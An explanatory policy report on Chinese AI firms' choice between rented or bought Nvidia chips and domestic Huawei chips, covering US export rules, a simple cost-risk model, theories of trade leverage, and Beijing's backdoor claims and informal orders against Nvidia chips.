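# Whether Chinese AI firms would rely on rented American chips or turn to domestic ones

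## The chips, the export rules and the three ways to get computing power

Chinese AI companies need large numbers of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The best chips on the open market come from American companies, above all Nvidia, but since October 2022 the US government has limited which of them can be exported to China. A Chinese firm can therefore get computing power in three ways: buy the American chips that Washington permits, rent American chips in data centres outside China, or use domestic chips, meaning those designed by Chinese companies. The choice also matters to governments, because it affects how much leverage Washington has over China. The US can influence China's conduct by threatening to withhold chips only as long as Chinese firms need American ones.

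Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The two generations that matter most here are Hopper, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, and the newer Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia's main Chinese rival is Huawei, the telecoms and phone company, whose AI chips are called Ascend. Among the chip buyers, ByteDance (the creator of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent run services with hundreds of millions of users and also develop their own models. DeepSeek and Moonshot are much smaller companies whose main business is AI models.

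The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American export rules. China has no single counterpart. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and data security, the State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition law, and the Ministry of Commerce runs trade investigations and China's own export controls. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology steer industrial investment.

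### What the chips do

The core of a language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To process a text, a computer turns the words into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer of the model, which does the same. The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor.

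Training builds a model by having a computer predict the next word of a text, measure its error, adjust the model's weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this over trillions of words. Training a leading model takes thousands of linked chips weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for users in two stages. The chip first processes the user's whole request at once, which is called prefill. It then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which is called decode.

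These jobs strain different parts of the chip. As IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains, training and prefill usually run up against arithmetic speed, while decode runs up against memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data. Each new token requires another pass through the model's weights but only a little arithmetic with each one, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time idle. (IFP, the Institute for Progress, is a Washington think tank critical of selling such chips to China. Its technical explanations do not depend on that view.)

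Modern AI chips cannot be made without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. The H100 and H200 have the same processor and arithmetic speed, but the H200 has six stacks of a newer HBM where the H100 has five. This gives the H200 about 40 percent more bandwidth, and Nvidia reports that it runs language models up to twice as fast. Nvidia made the H20 for China, to fit under the American limits, by cutting a Hopper chip's arithmetic speed to about 15 percent of an H100's while keeping plenty of memory bandwidth. The H20 is therefore poor for training but, as IFP concedes, competitive for some kinds of inference.

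Software is harder to quantify. Programmers usually rely on tools from the chip's maker, and a large share of the world's AI code is written for CUDA, Nvidia's set of tools. A firm that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code and use newer software, which IFP describes as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters. These problems affect training runs most, because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized and one failure can interrupt them all.

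### Two units for counting chips

Some chips are many times faster than others, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. (Using fewer bits, or binary digits, to store each number makes arithmetic faster but less precise.) By IFP's figures, an H20 can perform 296 trillion of these operations per second and an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion, so nearly seven H20s equal one H100e. Huawei's Ascend 910C equals about three quarters of an H100e.

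Epoch AI calls H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications, and real performance can differ. The measure excludes memory, so it undervalues the H20 for inference and rates the H200 no higher than the H100. It probably overvalues Huawei's chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at DeepSeek put the 910C at 60 percent of an H100, well below the figure based on its specifications.

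American regulators use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 and H200 perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so their TPP is 15,832 (989.5 × 16), the figure in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. The 8-bit speed gives the same TPP, because halving the bits doubles the speed.

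An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the original limit as 4,800, less than a third of that. The H20, at roughly 2,400, falls below this limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a limit of 21,000, high enough to let the H200 through. The newest rule on rentals begins to apply at 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. For comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI had 150,000 H100s in its Colossus data centre as of June 2025, according to IFP.

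The two units give different results for Blackwell chips, which can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. By IFP's figures, the GB300, a Blackwell product, has 2.5 times the H100's speed at 8 bits but about 3.8 times its TPP, because TPP counts the faster 4-bit mode. IFP considers such TPP comparisons misleading because developers still do most of their training at 8 bits or more. Two estimates of American and Chinese computing power can therefore differ just because they use different units.

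### Buying, renting and using domestic chips

A firm that buys American chips holds the hardware, usually in a data centre in China. The US government can stop further shipments at very short notice. On 9 April 2025 it told NVIDIA that exporting the H20 to China now required a licence, and NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer had a market for (NVIDIA, 2025). A sales ban slows the growth of a Chinese firm's computing power but does not remove the chips it already has. IFP estimates that developers have trained leading models on a given generation of chips for about four years, and older chips can still be used for inference after that.

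Beijing can also close this route, and about as fast. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration in effect blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Smuggling, the illegal form of buying, also leaves the Chinese user holding the hardware, but the authorities have to intercept it on the way.

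When a Chinese firm rents chips, they stay with their owner, which may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft or Google) or a neocloud (a newer firm that mainly rents out AI chips). The Chinese firm's engineers log in over the internet, run their jobs and download the results, which regulators call remote access. In principle, there is plenty to rent. Five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all of them except Meta are major cloud companies. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* described ByteDance and other Chinese firms as already having "unfettered access" to chips abroad through cloud companies.

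Renting grew out of a gap in the export rules. A Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May, sales to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China need a licence wherever the buyer is. But if a Malaysian or Singaporean company bought the chips and a Chinese one only used them, the controls on physical exports did not clearly apply. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have restricted such access, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The gap remained until the November 2026 rule, which requires a licence for chips that give Chinese companies large amounts of remote computing power.

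Rented computing power can be cut off faster than any other supply. The owner can close the tenant's account in minutes, leaving the tenant with its models and data but no chips. The host country's government can force the owner to do so. Washington can also put pressure on the owner: under the new rule, operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). In principle, renting gives the United States its strongest control over supply, but that control depends on knowing who the tenant is. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes one owner, Megaspeed International of Singapore, which serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast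 Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

Domestic chips and their owners are both in China, so no foreign government can recall the chips. Producing them, however, still depends on foreign suppliers. Chinese factories need imported machines, and the United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024. Cutting off such inputs takes months or years to have an effect, because manufacturers can stockpile them and look for substitutes. Manufacturers can also evade the controls. Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, from TSMC, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. Ascend chips that contain those dies are domestic only in their design, since TSMC is a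 Taiwanese manufacturer.

Washington has also tried to restrict the use of the finished chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls and that using them would be a violation too. The warning has little force against companies that operate only in China, though it is a real threat to those with business abroad. For now, the small supply of domestic chips is a tighter limit than the warning. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

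A firm can use more than one of these routes. According to IFP, DeepSeek has owned Nvidia H800s, used Blackwell chips through the cloud and, under pressure from Beijing, worked with Huawei's chips.

### The American rules in order

Most of these rules require a licence rather than banning sales outright, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces in advance how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it will nearly always refuse, which some lawyers regard as an effective ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to* (2026). Under "case-by-case review", which the law firm Pillsbury identifies as the new standard for the H200, an exporter that meets the conditions has a real chance of approval. The first of the rules dates from 7 October 2022, as BIS's *Implementation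 of Additional Export Controls* (2023) confirms.

| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the restrictions to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 limits. | Congressional Research Service |
| 9 April 2025 | The US government tells Nvidia that H20 exports to China need a licence. | NVIDIA |
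| July–August 2025 | Washington reverses course and approves H20 sales, for 15 percent of the proceeds. | Congressional Research Service |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China, for a 25 percent fee. | Pillsbury |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. | Bureau of Industry and Security |
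| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP. | Morrison Foerster |

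## Why a Chinese firm might stay with American chips or leave them

Rented American chips are better than domestic ones and cost less for the same work, but a firm can more easily lose access to them. A small model helps show how much of that risk a firm should accept before it switches, and why Beijing might want it to switch sooner. The model's numbers are all illustrative.

### The firm's calculation

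Suppose a year of rented American computing power costs 1 and the same amount of work on domestic chips costs k. Besides the price of the chips, k includes the extra machines and electricity that slower chips need for the same job, and the engineering time to adapt code to them. Each year the firm has probability p of losing its rented chips, which would cause damage L through interrupted training runs, late models and lost customers. L is in the same unit as the costs, so L = 2 means damage worth two years' rent.

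Renting then costs 1 + pL a year on average, while domestic chips cost k. The firm does better by renting as long as 1 + pL is less than k, which is the same as

p < (k − 1) / L.

With k = 1.8 and L = 2, the threshold is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. A firm that expects a 30 percent chance of a cut-off each year keeps renting, because its average cost is 1.6, compared with 1.8 for domestic chips. At 50 percent, the average cost of renting rises to 2 and the firm switches. The threshold is high because the firm would pay the extra 0.8 for domestic chips every year, while the cut-off might never come. If domestic chips improved until k was 1.2, the threshold would drop to 0.1. A ban by Beijing or Washington would affect the firm in the same way, so p covers both.

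A firm can also prepare for a cut-off by adapting its software to domestic chips in advance and keeping some of them running. Once it has paid for that work, k might fall to 1.5, and L might fall to 1 because the firm could move its most urgent jobs to domestic chips. The threshold would then rise to 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. The prepared firm accepts more risk and may rent for longer, yet a cut-off would do it only half as much damage. Large rentals are therefore poor evidence of American leverage unless one also knows how well the firms could manage without the rented chips.

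### Where Beijing and the firm disagree

An order for domestic chips benefits people other than the buyer. The chipmaker earns money for its next design and learns from its customers' complaints, and the country becomes less exposed to foreign pressure. The firm that places the order has little reason to count any of this. If the wider benefit is worth b per unit, domestic chips in effect cost the state only k − b, and it prefers renting only while

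p < (k − 1 − b) / L.

With b = 0.4, the state's threshold is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. At any risk between 0.2 and 0.4, the firm wants to rent and the state wants it to use domestic chips. At 0.3, for example, renting costs 1.6 on average, while domestic chips cost the firm 1.8 and the state 1.4. Beijing could persuade the firm with a subsidy of a little over 0.2 per unit, or it could order the firm to use domestic chips.

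The true value of b is hard to know. Beijing wants strong Chinese AI models as well as a strong chip industry, and better models also benefit people other than their developers. If slower chips hold those models back, the loss offsets some of b, and possibly all of it.

### When domestic chips are scarce

The model so far puts no limit on how many domestic chips a firm can get at cost k. Suppose Chinese makers can produce at most 40 units a year and Chinese firms rent another 60 abroad. If the makers already sell all 40, a ban on renting cannot raise their sales in the short run, and Chinese firms' total supply falls from 100 units to 40. If the makers sell only 25, the ban raises their sales by 15, and total supply falls from 85 units to 40. Rentals therefore displace domestic sales only up to the number of chips that domestic makers have unsold or could produce in idle factories.

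Chinese chip output is small. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited IFP estimates that put Huawei's 2026 output at no more than about 2 percent of American production. But firms may turn down even scarce chips if they work badly, so low output does not prove that every chip finds a willing buyer.

Scarcity also changes the other terms of the model. It raises k, because buyers bid against one another, and lowers b in the short run, because a firm that orders from a sold-out maker only takes chips from another Chinese buyer. Orders placed years ahead can add more to b, because they help pay for new factories.

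### Dependence and the effort to escape it

The economist Albert Hirschman analyzed how trade gives governments power over each other in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which the economist Barry Eichengreen credits with founding geoeconomics. Any government can stop trade across its borders, and this gives it influence over a partner that would struggle without that trade. The influence grows with the partner's gains from the trade, the time and pain of adjusting to its loss, and the strength of the groups in the partner country that want to keep it. For chips, the gain corresponds to k − 1 and the pain of adjustment to L. The groups that want to keep the trade would be the Chinese AI companies, which can press Beijing to avoid a break with Washington.

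A larger loss from a cut-off, L, strengthens Washington's threat but also gives firms more reason to leave. If L were 4 instead of 2, a cut-off would do twice the damage, but the firm would switch once the risk of one reached 0.2 instead of 0.4. Each threat also raises the firm's estimate of that risk, p.

In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his own earlier work for neglecting how dependent countries respond. He argued that a dominant country has many other concerns, while the dependent one pays close attention to the relationship and may work harder to escape it than the dominant country works to preserve it. Trade data give this some support. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) found that countries whose relations are worsening adjust their trade to gain power before the disputes they expect. But this result concerns trade in general, and most goods are much easier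 to replace than AI chips.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines whole networks, not just pairs of countries. Many economic networks grow around a few hubs, partly because new users join where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"), provided it has suitable laws and agencies. With its allies' agreement, the United States could do both through SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. On the internet, it could collect information but had no institutions for making American companies cut other countries off.

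Computing power also has a hub, because Chinese firms can rent from many operators in Asia but most of those operators need Nvidia's chips, which puts them within reach of American export rules. The November 2026 rule uses this position and also gives American officials more information. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Cloud companies could in principle reveal much more than names. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that they have the technical means to monitor what customers run, though they generally say they don't. US law already lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud companies.

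Farrell and Newman warned that heavy use of such power drives its targets away. They argue that states stay in a network only while they gain more than they lose from it, and the firm in the model keeps renting on the same condition. For example, they write that Beijing appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers, and its need for chip factories of its own, after the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018.

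### Why a rented chip gives more leverage than a sold one

Suppose a firm buys 25 units of American chips a year and trains its best models on each batch for four years, roughly the useful life that IFP estimates for a generation of chips. Once it has bought four batches, it has 100 units for that work at any time. If Washington then bans sales, the firm still has 75 suitable units after a year and 50 after two, which gives it time to find replacements. If it rented all 100 units instead, it could lose them at once.

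Jessica Brandt, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made this case in its December 2025 briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, soon after President Trump approved H200 sales. She argued that if the United States wanted to keep China dependent and earn money, it would do better to rent China computing power than to sell it chips. American companies could end access at any stage, tenants would find it harder to divert chips unnoticed, and every renewal would be a chance to negotiate. American cloud companies, as well as chip designers, would earn money. She did not expect renting or selling to stop China from developing its own chips. Her argument applies best to American cloud companies, since Washington has only indirect control over foreign owners of the chips.

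A seller's eagerness can also give the buyer leverage. Rush Doshi, another fellow at the Council, argued at the same briefing that Beijing had turned down the H20 partly because it hoped for a better offer, and Washington then approved the H200.

The threat to close one route to American chips is weak while another stays open. If a firm cannot buy American chips but can rent equally good ones at a similar price, a sales ban does it almost no harm, so L for that ban is close to zero. As Tan points out, blocking remote access would therefore make export licences a stronger bargaining tool, especially for chips slightly better than China's own. Likewise, every H200 that a Chinese firm buys or smuggles reduces the harm from losing its rentals.

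A firm that rents American chips on a long contract has to consider the risk of a cut-off over the whole term. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. If the chance of a cut-off is 10 percent each year, the chance of at least one is 41 percent over five years and 52 percent over seven.

Once the firm has signed a rental contract, it has less reason to leave. If it must pay the rent whether or not it uses the chips, domestic chips cost it k on top of the rent. It then stays as long as pL is below k, and with the original numbers the threshold for p rises from 0.4 to 1.8 / 2 = 0.9. The firm may keep using American chips long after it stops trusting the supply. Its rentals would fall only when its contracts ran out, so current rentals partly reflect what firms believed several years ago.

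A long contract leaves fewer of the renewals that Brandt wanted to use for bargaining, though Washington can still put pressure on the owner. If access were cut off partway through, an owner that had built a data centre for a Chinese tenant would lose years of income, and the host country would lose business. Both therefore have reason to lobby Washington against a cut-off. This means the supplier's side also has groups with a stake in the trade, which Hirschman expected to find in the dependent country.

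### The case for keeping China dependent

Tan reports Nvidia's contention that broad access to American computing power locks foreign developers into American technology. Jensen Huang, its former chief executive, was the best-known advocate of selling to China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, put more weight on the effect on Huawei. In January 2026, BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* summarised the administration's argument that American exports discourage Chinese competitors from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the bluntest version on CNBC in July 2025, saying the aim was to sell China "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He said the United States was offering only its fourth-best chips.

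In the model, sales of American chips are supposed to keep k high because Huawei earns less and improves more slowly, while Chinese programmers keep writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which makes switching later expensive.

The effect on Huawei's income depends on whether Huawei has chips it cannot sell, and on Beijing, which can guarantee domestic makers orders or money whatever Nvidia sells. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who also spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, said that attempts to drive out Chinese producers by flooding their market had failed in every other product category for decades because subsidies kept those producers in business. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made a similar argument to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His testimony, published as FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese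 Communist Party* (2026), says that Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. It also quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who told state media that the purpose of importing technology "is to catch up better". The remark suggests that Beijing can permit imports and still refuse to depend on them.

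Supporters of chip sales can answer that subsidies pay for factories more easily than they change programmers' habits. This is reasonable, since a chip with few users has few people finding faults in its software. But Lutnick's remark probably hurt their cause. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* relays a Financial Times report that Beijing's push away from foreign chips intensified after the remark. Announcing that dependence is the goal gives China a reason to expect threats and to value its own chips more highly.

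Horowitz opposed the H200 decision but also offered a better defence of it, which does not rely on the claim about dependence. The argument is that if the AI competition lasts a generation, neither country can permanently shut the other out and no single chip is critical, so American companies might as well earn money from the sales.

### The case that access strengthens a rival

Chris McGuire is among the most prominent opponents of selling American AI chips to China. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he spent a decade as a State Department official and worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden. In testimony to a House committee, McGuire (2025) said that American AI chips were five times as good as China's best and were produced in much greater numbers. At the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, he called computing power America's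 biggest advantage over China in AI and said China was equal or ahead in areas such as data, talent and electricity. American chips would therefore supply what Chinese developers most lack. He expected large H200 sales to help them close the gap with American models and to let Chinese cloud companies build cheap data centres around the world. He thought a few chips would make little difference, because developing leading models takes very large numbers of them.

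On similar grounds, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had opposed sales of a weaker chip, the H20, arguing in a letter to Lutnick that it significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. Sacks drew the opposite conclusion and regarded the H20 as a bulwark against Huawei, according to Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair*.

McGuire agrees with Sacks that American technology should spread as widely as possible, but by American technology he means American chips in American clouds running American models. Selling chips to a Chinese cloud company that runs Chinese models helps a competitor to that whole system. By his definition, renting chips to Chinese firms through an American cloud is better than selling them, but the firms can still use the chips to train their own models.

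The main objection to withholding chips is that it speeds up the search for substitutes. Horowitz, who largely shares McGuire's view of the H200, said that export controls generally buy time but do not prevent a country from developing a technology. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) reports that Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking machines, who also had business to protect, used a similar argument to oppose a ban on servicing their machines in China. They said the ban would help China depend less on foreign suppliers and that they would lose their view of what happens inside Chinese factories. Defenders of the controls think a delay of some years is worth having if AI improves quickly during that time.

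Much of the dispute between Sacks and McGuire depends on whether Huawei can sell every chip it makes. If it can, Nvidia's sales take little business from Huawei and mainly add to China's computing power, as McGuire fears. If it can't, American competition deprives Huawei of orders and experience, as Sacks hopes, provided that Beijing lets firms choose.

### The case for saving the cloud lever

Until November 2026, some argued that Washington should leave rentals alone for the time being. Tan sets out their reasoning without fully adopting it. If Chinese AI became much more threatening, the United States could quickly reduce China's computing power by ending remote access, but it could "pull this lever only once". Using it early would gain little and sacrifice future leverage. It would also end a possible source of intelligence and give Beijing another reason to replace American technology.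 Beijing might also retaliate. After Washington extended its export rules to more Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, and China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets.

Waiting makes sense only if American leverage lasts. If Chinese firms' preparations cut L by a quarter each year, it would fall from 2 to about 0.8 in three years, and the firms would have trained models on American chips the whole time. Tan himself describes American leverage as waning, because Beijing increasingly requires companies to use domestic chips. He concludes that Washington will eventually need some limit on cloud access if it wants to keep China from the most advanced AI.

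The claim that the lever works only once is also too strong. A government that requires licences can grant them, attach conditions and later refuse renewals. Tan suggests that the legal authority to restrict cloud access might win concessions even if officials never used it. But a firm that has lost its chips once will assume a higher p afterwards, even if Washington relents.

Washington has now used some of its leverage over Chinese firms that rent American chips. Because the November 2026 rule works through licences, American officials can still threaten to refuse or withdraw them. How useful that threat is depends on how many Chinese firms keep their access under licence and how quickly the others find chips elsewhere.

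## Beijing's security warnings and orders to use Chinese chips

Beijing can also cut Chinese firms off from American chips, at least inside China, and since 2024 it has increasingly pressed them, mostly in private, to use domestic ones. Chinese authorities have publicly issued security warnings, summoned Nvidia and protested against American rules, but almost everything outsiders know about the orders to use domestic chips comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

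The pressure began before the authorities publicly accused Nvidia of anything. *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024) cites a September 2024 Bloomberg report that regulators had steered AI companies away from the H20, then the most powerful AI chip Nvidia could sell in China. Ten months later, the authorities publicly alleged that the H20 might contain back doors, or hidden means of access. A wish to help Chinese chipmakers would explain the earlier guidance at least as well as a fear of spying would.

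### The summons of July 2025

On 21 July 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on the messaging app WeChat that some foreign chips, devices and software might have back doors built in during design or manufacture. It suggested using domestic chips and operating systems for key confidential posts. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors in its H20 chips and submit supporting documents. Washington had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier, according to *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Associated Press report published by CTV News.

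Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement. The regulator gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It did not name the experts or describe a flaw in the H20. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

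The summons had little legal force. Geopolitechs explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty, and that Nvidia risked fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) at that stage. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in March 2023 and failed the company that May. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and companies outside the ban also became wary of buying them. The summons of Nvidia reminded Chinese buyers of Micron's case, though it did not ban purchases of the H20.

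### What a back door would require

A chip used to spy on its owner would have to send data out through the data centre's network. The operator can inspect or block unexpected traffic on that network, so large thefts would be hard to hide.

A remote shut-off needs far less communication. One short command could disable the chip, or a built-in timer could stop it unless it was regularly reauthorised. An operator can block the command by keeping the chips offline, and would soon discover the timer because the offline chips would stop working. A hidden trigger, such as a rare sequence of inputs that makes the chip fail, is much harder to rule out. Ordinary testing would almost never produce the sequence, and few buyers could examine a chip's billions of transistors.

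A trusted server at a known place can check a chip's location without a satellite receiver. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip takes at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up, so making a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore would require extracting its key and using it on a machine there. The check itself reveals nothing about the work the chip is doing.

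The CAC published no technical evidence that the H20 could do any of these things, and none has emerged since. Even experts who supported the summons spoke of the risks conditionally. In CTILS' *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, discussed what would follow if Nvidia's chips had such risks.

Nvidia answered at greater length in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese. It distinguished optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "remote wipe", from a switch hardwired into a chip, which it called a permanent flaw that hackers would exploit. Its example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia's denial proves little, because the company had billions of dollars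 in sales to protect. But it also had a strong reason not to build a back door, since the discovery of one would ruin its business far beyond China.

Part of the CAC's complaint has since gained support. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors a chip-tracking bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could build the required location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but adds that they put nothing in writing. This makes it reasonable for Beijing to worry about future chips, but it does not show that Nvidia had put tracking into the H20.

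### The Chip Security Act

Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, is the main source of that worry. Within a year of becoming law, it would make the US Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, so that officials could detect illegal diversion. As Rehman points out in *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* (2026), the department could choose among several mechanisms. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American companies that operate the chips themselves, location checks like those described above, and other methods left to the Commerce Secretary. Human inspectors alone could therefore satisfy the law, and none of the methods named in the draft switches a chip off.

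The bill has critics in the United States too. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Rehman thinks the bill is too weak because owners who expect a periodic audit can move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says location checks would not enable government surveillance and would let Washington approve more exports because it could tell where the chips had gone.

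Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The indictment gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Congressional negotiators have since added the bill to the annual defence bill, whose text they released on 8 December 2026. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text still needed final votes in both chambers, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

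If the bill becomes law, its effect will depend on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. A location check would put an American verification system inside chips that Chinese companies legally buy and install at home, which would give the CAC a concrete objection. It would matter much less to a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because those chips are supposed to be there. American tracking could therefore give Beijing another reason to discourage purchases without making rentals less attractive.

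### Orders that Beijing has not published

In August 2025, unnamed sources told Bloomberg about notices that discouraged a range of companies from using the H20. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), the guidance was strongest for government and national security work by state enterprises or private companies. MLex's *China presses tech giants to cut back on Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that agencies including the CAC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave guidance to, or met with, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

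Regulators also asked companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy domestic chips, according to *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*, a news report reposted by aggregoctt. Some companies planned to cut their orders as a result. One data-centre operator said that buying the H20 was "not banned but has kind of become a politically incorrect thing to do". Companies that need the regulator's goodwill in other matters may respond to such questions almost as readily as to a ban. The repost is a weak source, but its account is consistent with the others.

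In September, the CAC reportedly issued firmer instructions, telling ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying and testing certain Nvidia chips. The Congressional Research Service names the RTX Pro 6000D. *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers* (2025), an article on an investor site, adds the H20 and calls the measure a formal ban. The CAC did not publish the order, so its exact scope is uncertain.

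In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres less than 30 percent complete to remove all foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects nearer completion. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* notes that Beijing had not announced the guidance, which also affected the American chipmakers AMD and Intel. The percentage makes this the most precise of the reported orders, and it is easy to enforce because the state is funding the projects.

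Later that month, two ByteDance employees told The Information that regulators had barred the company, which is private, from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese firm, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*.

These reports differ in detail, but several news organisations with their own sources describe the same shift from advice to prohibition. Keeping the orders private lets Beijing relax them for one company or chip without admitting a change of policy, and it leaves foreign governments with no text to challenge.

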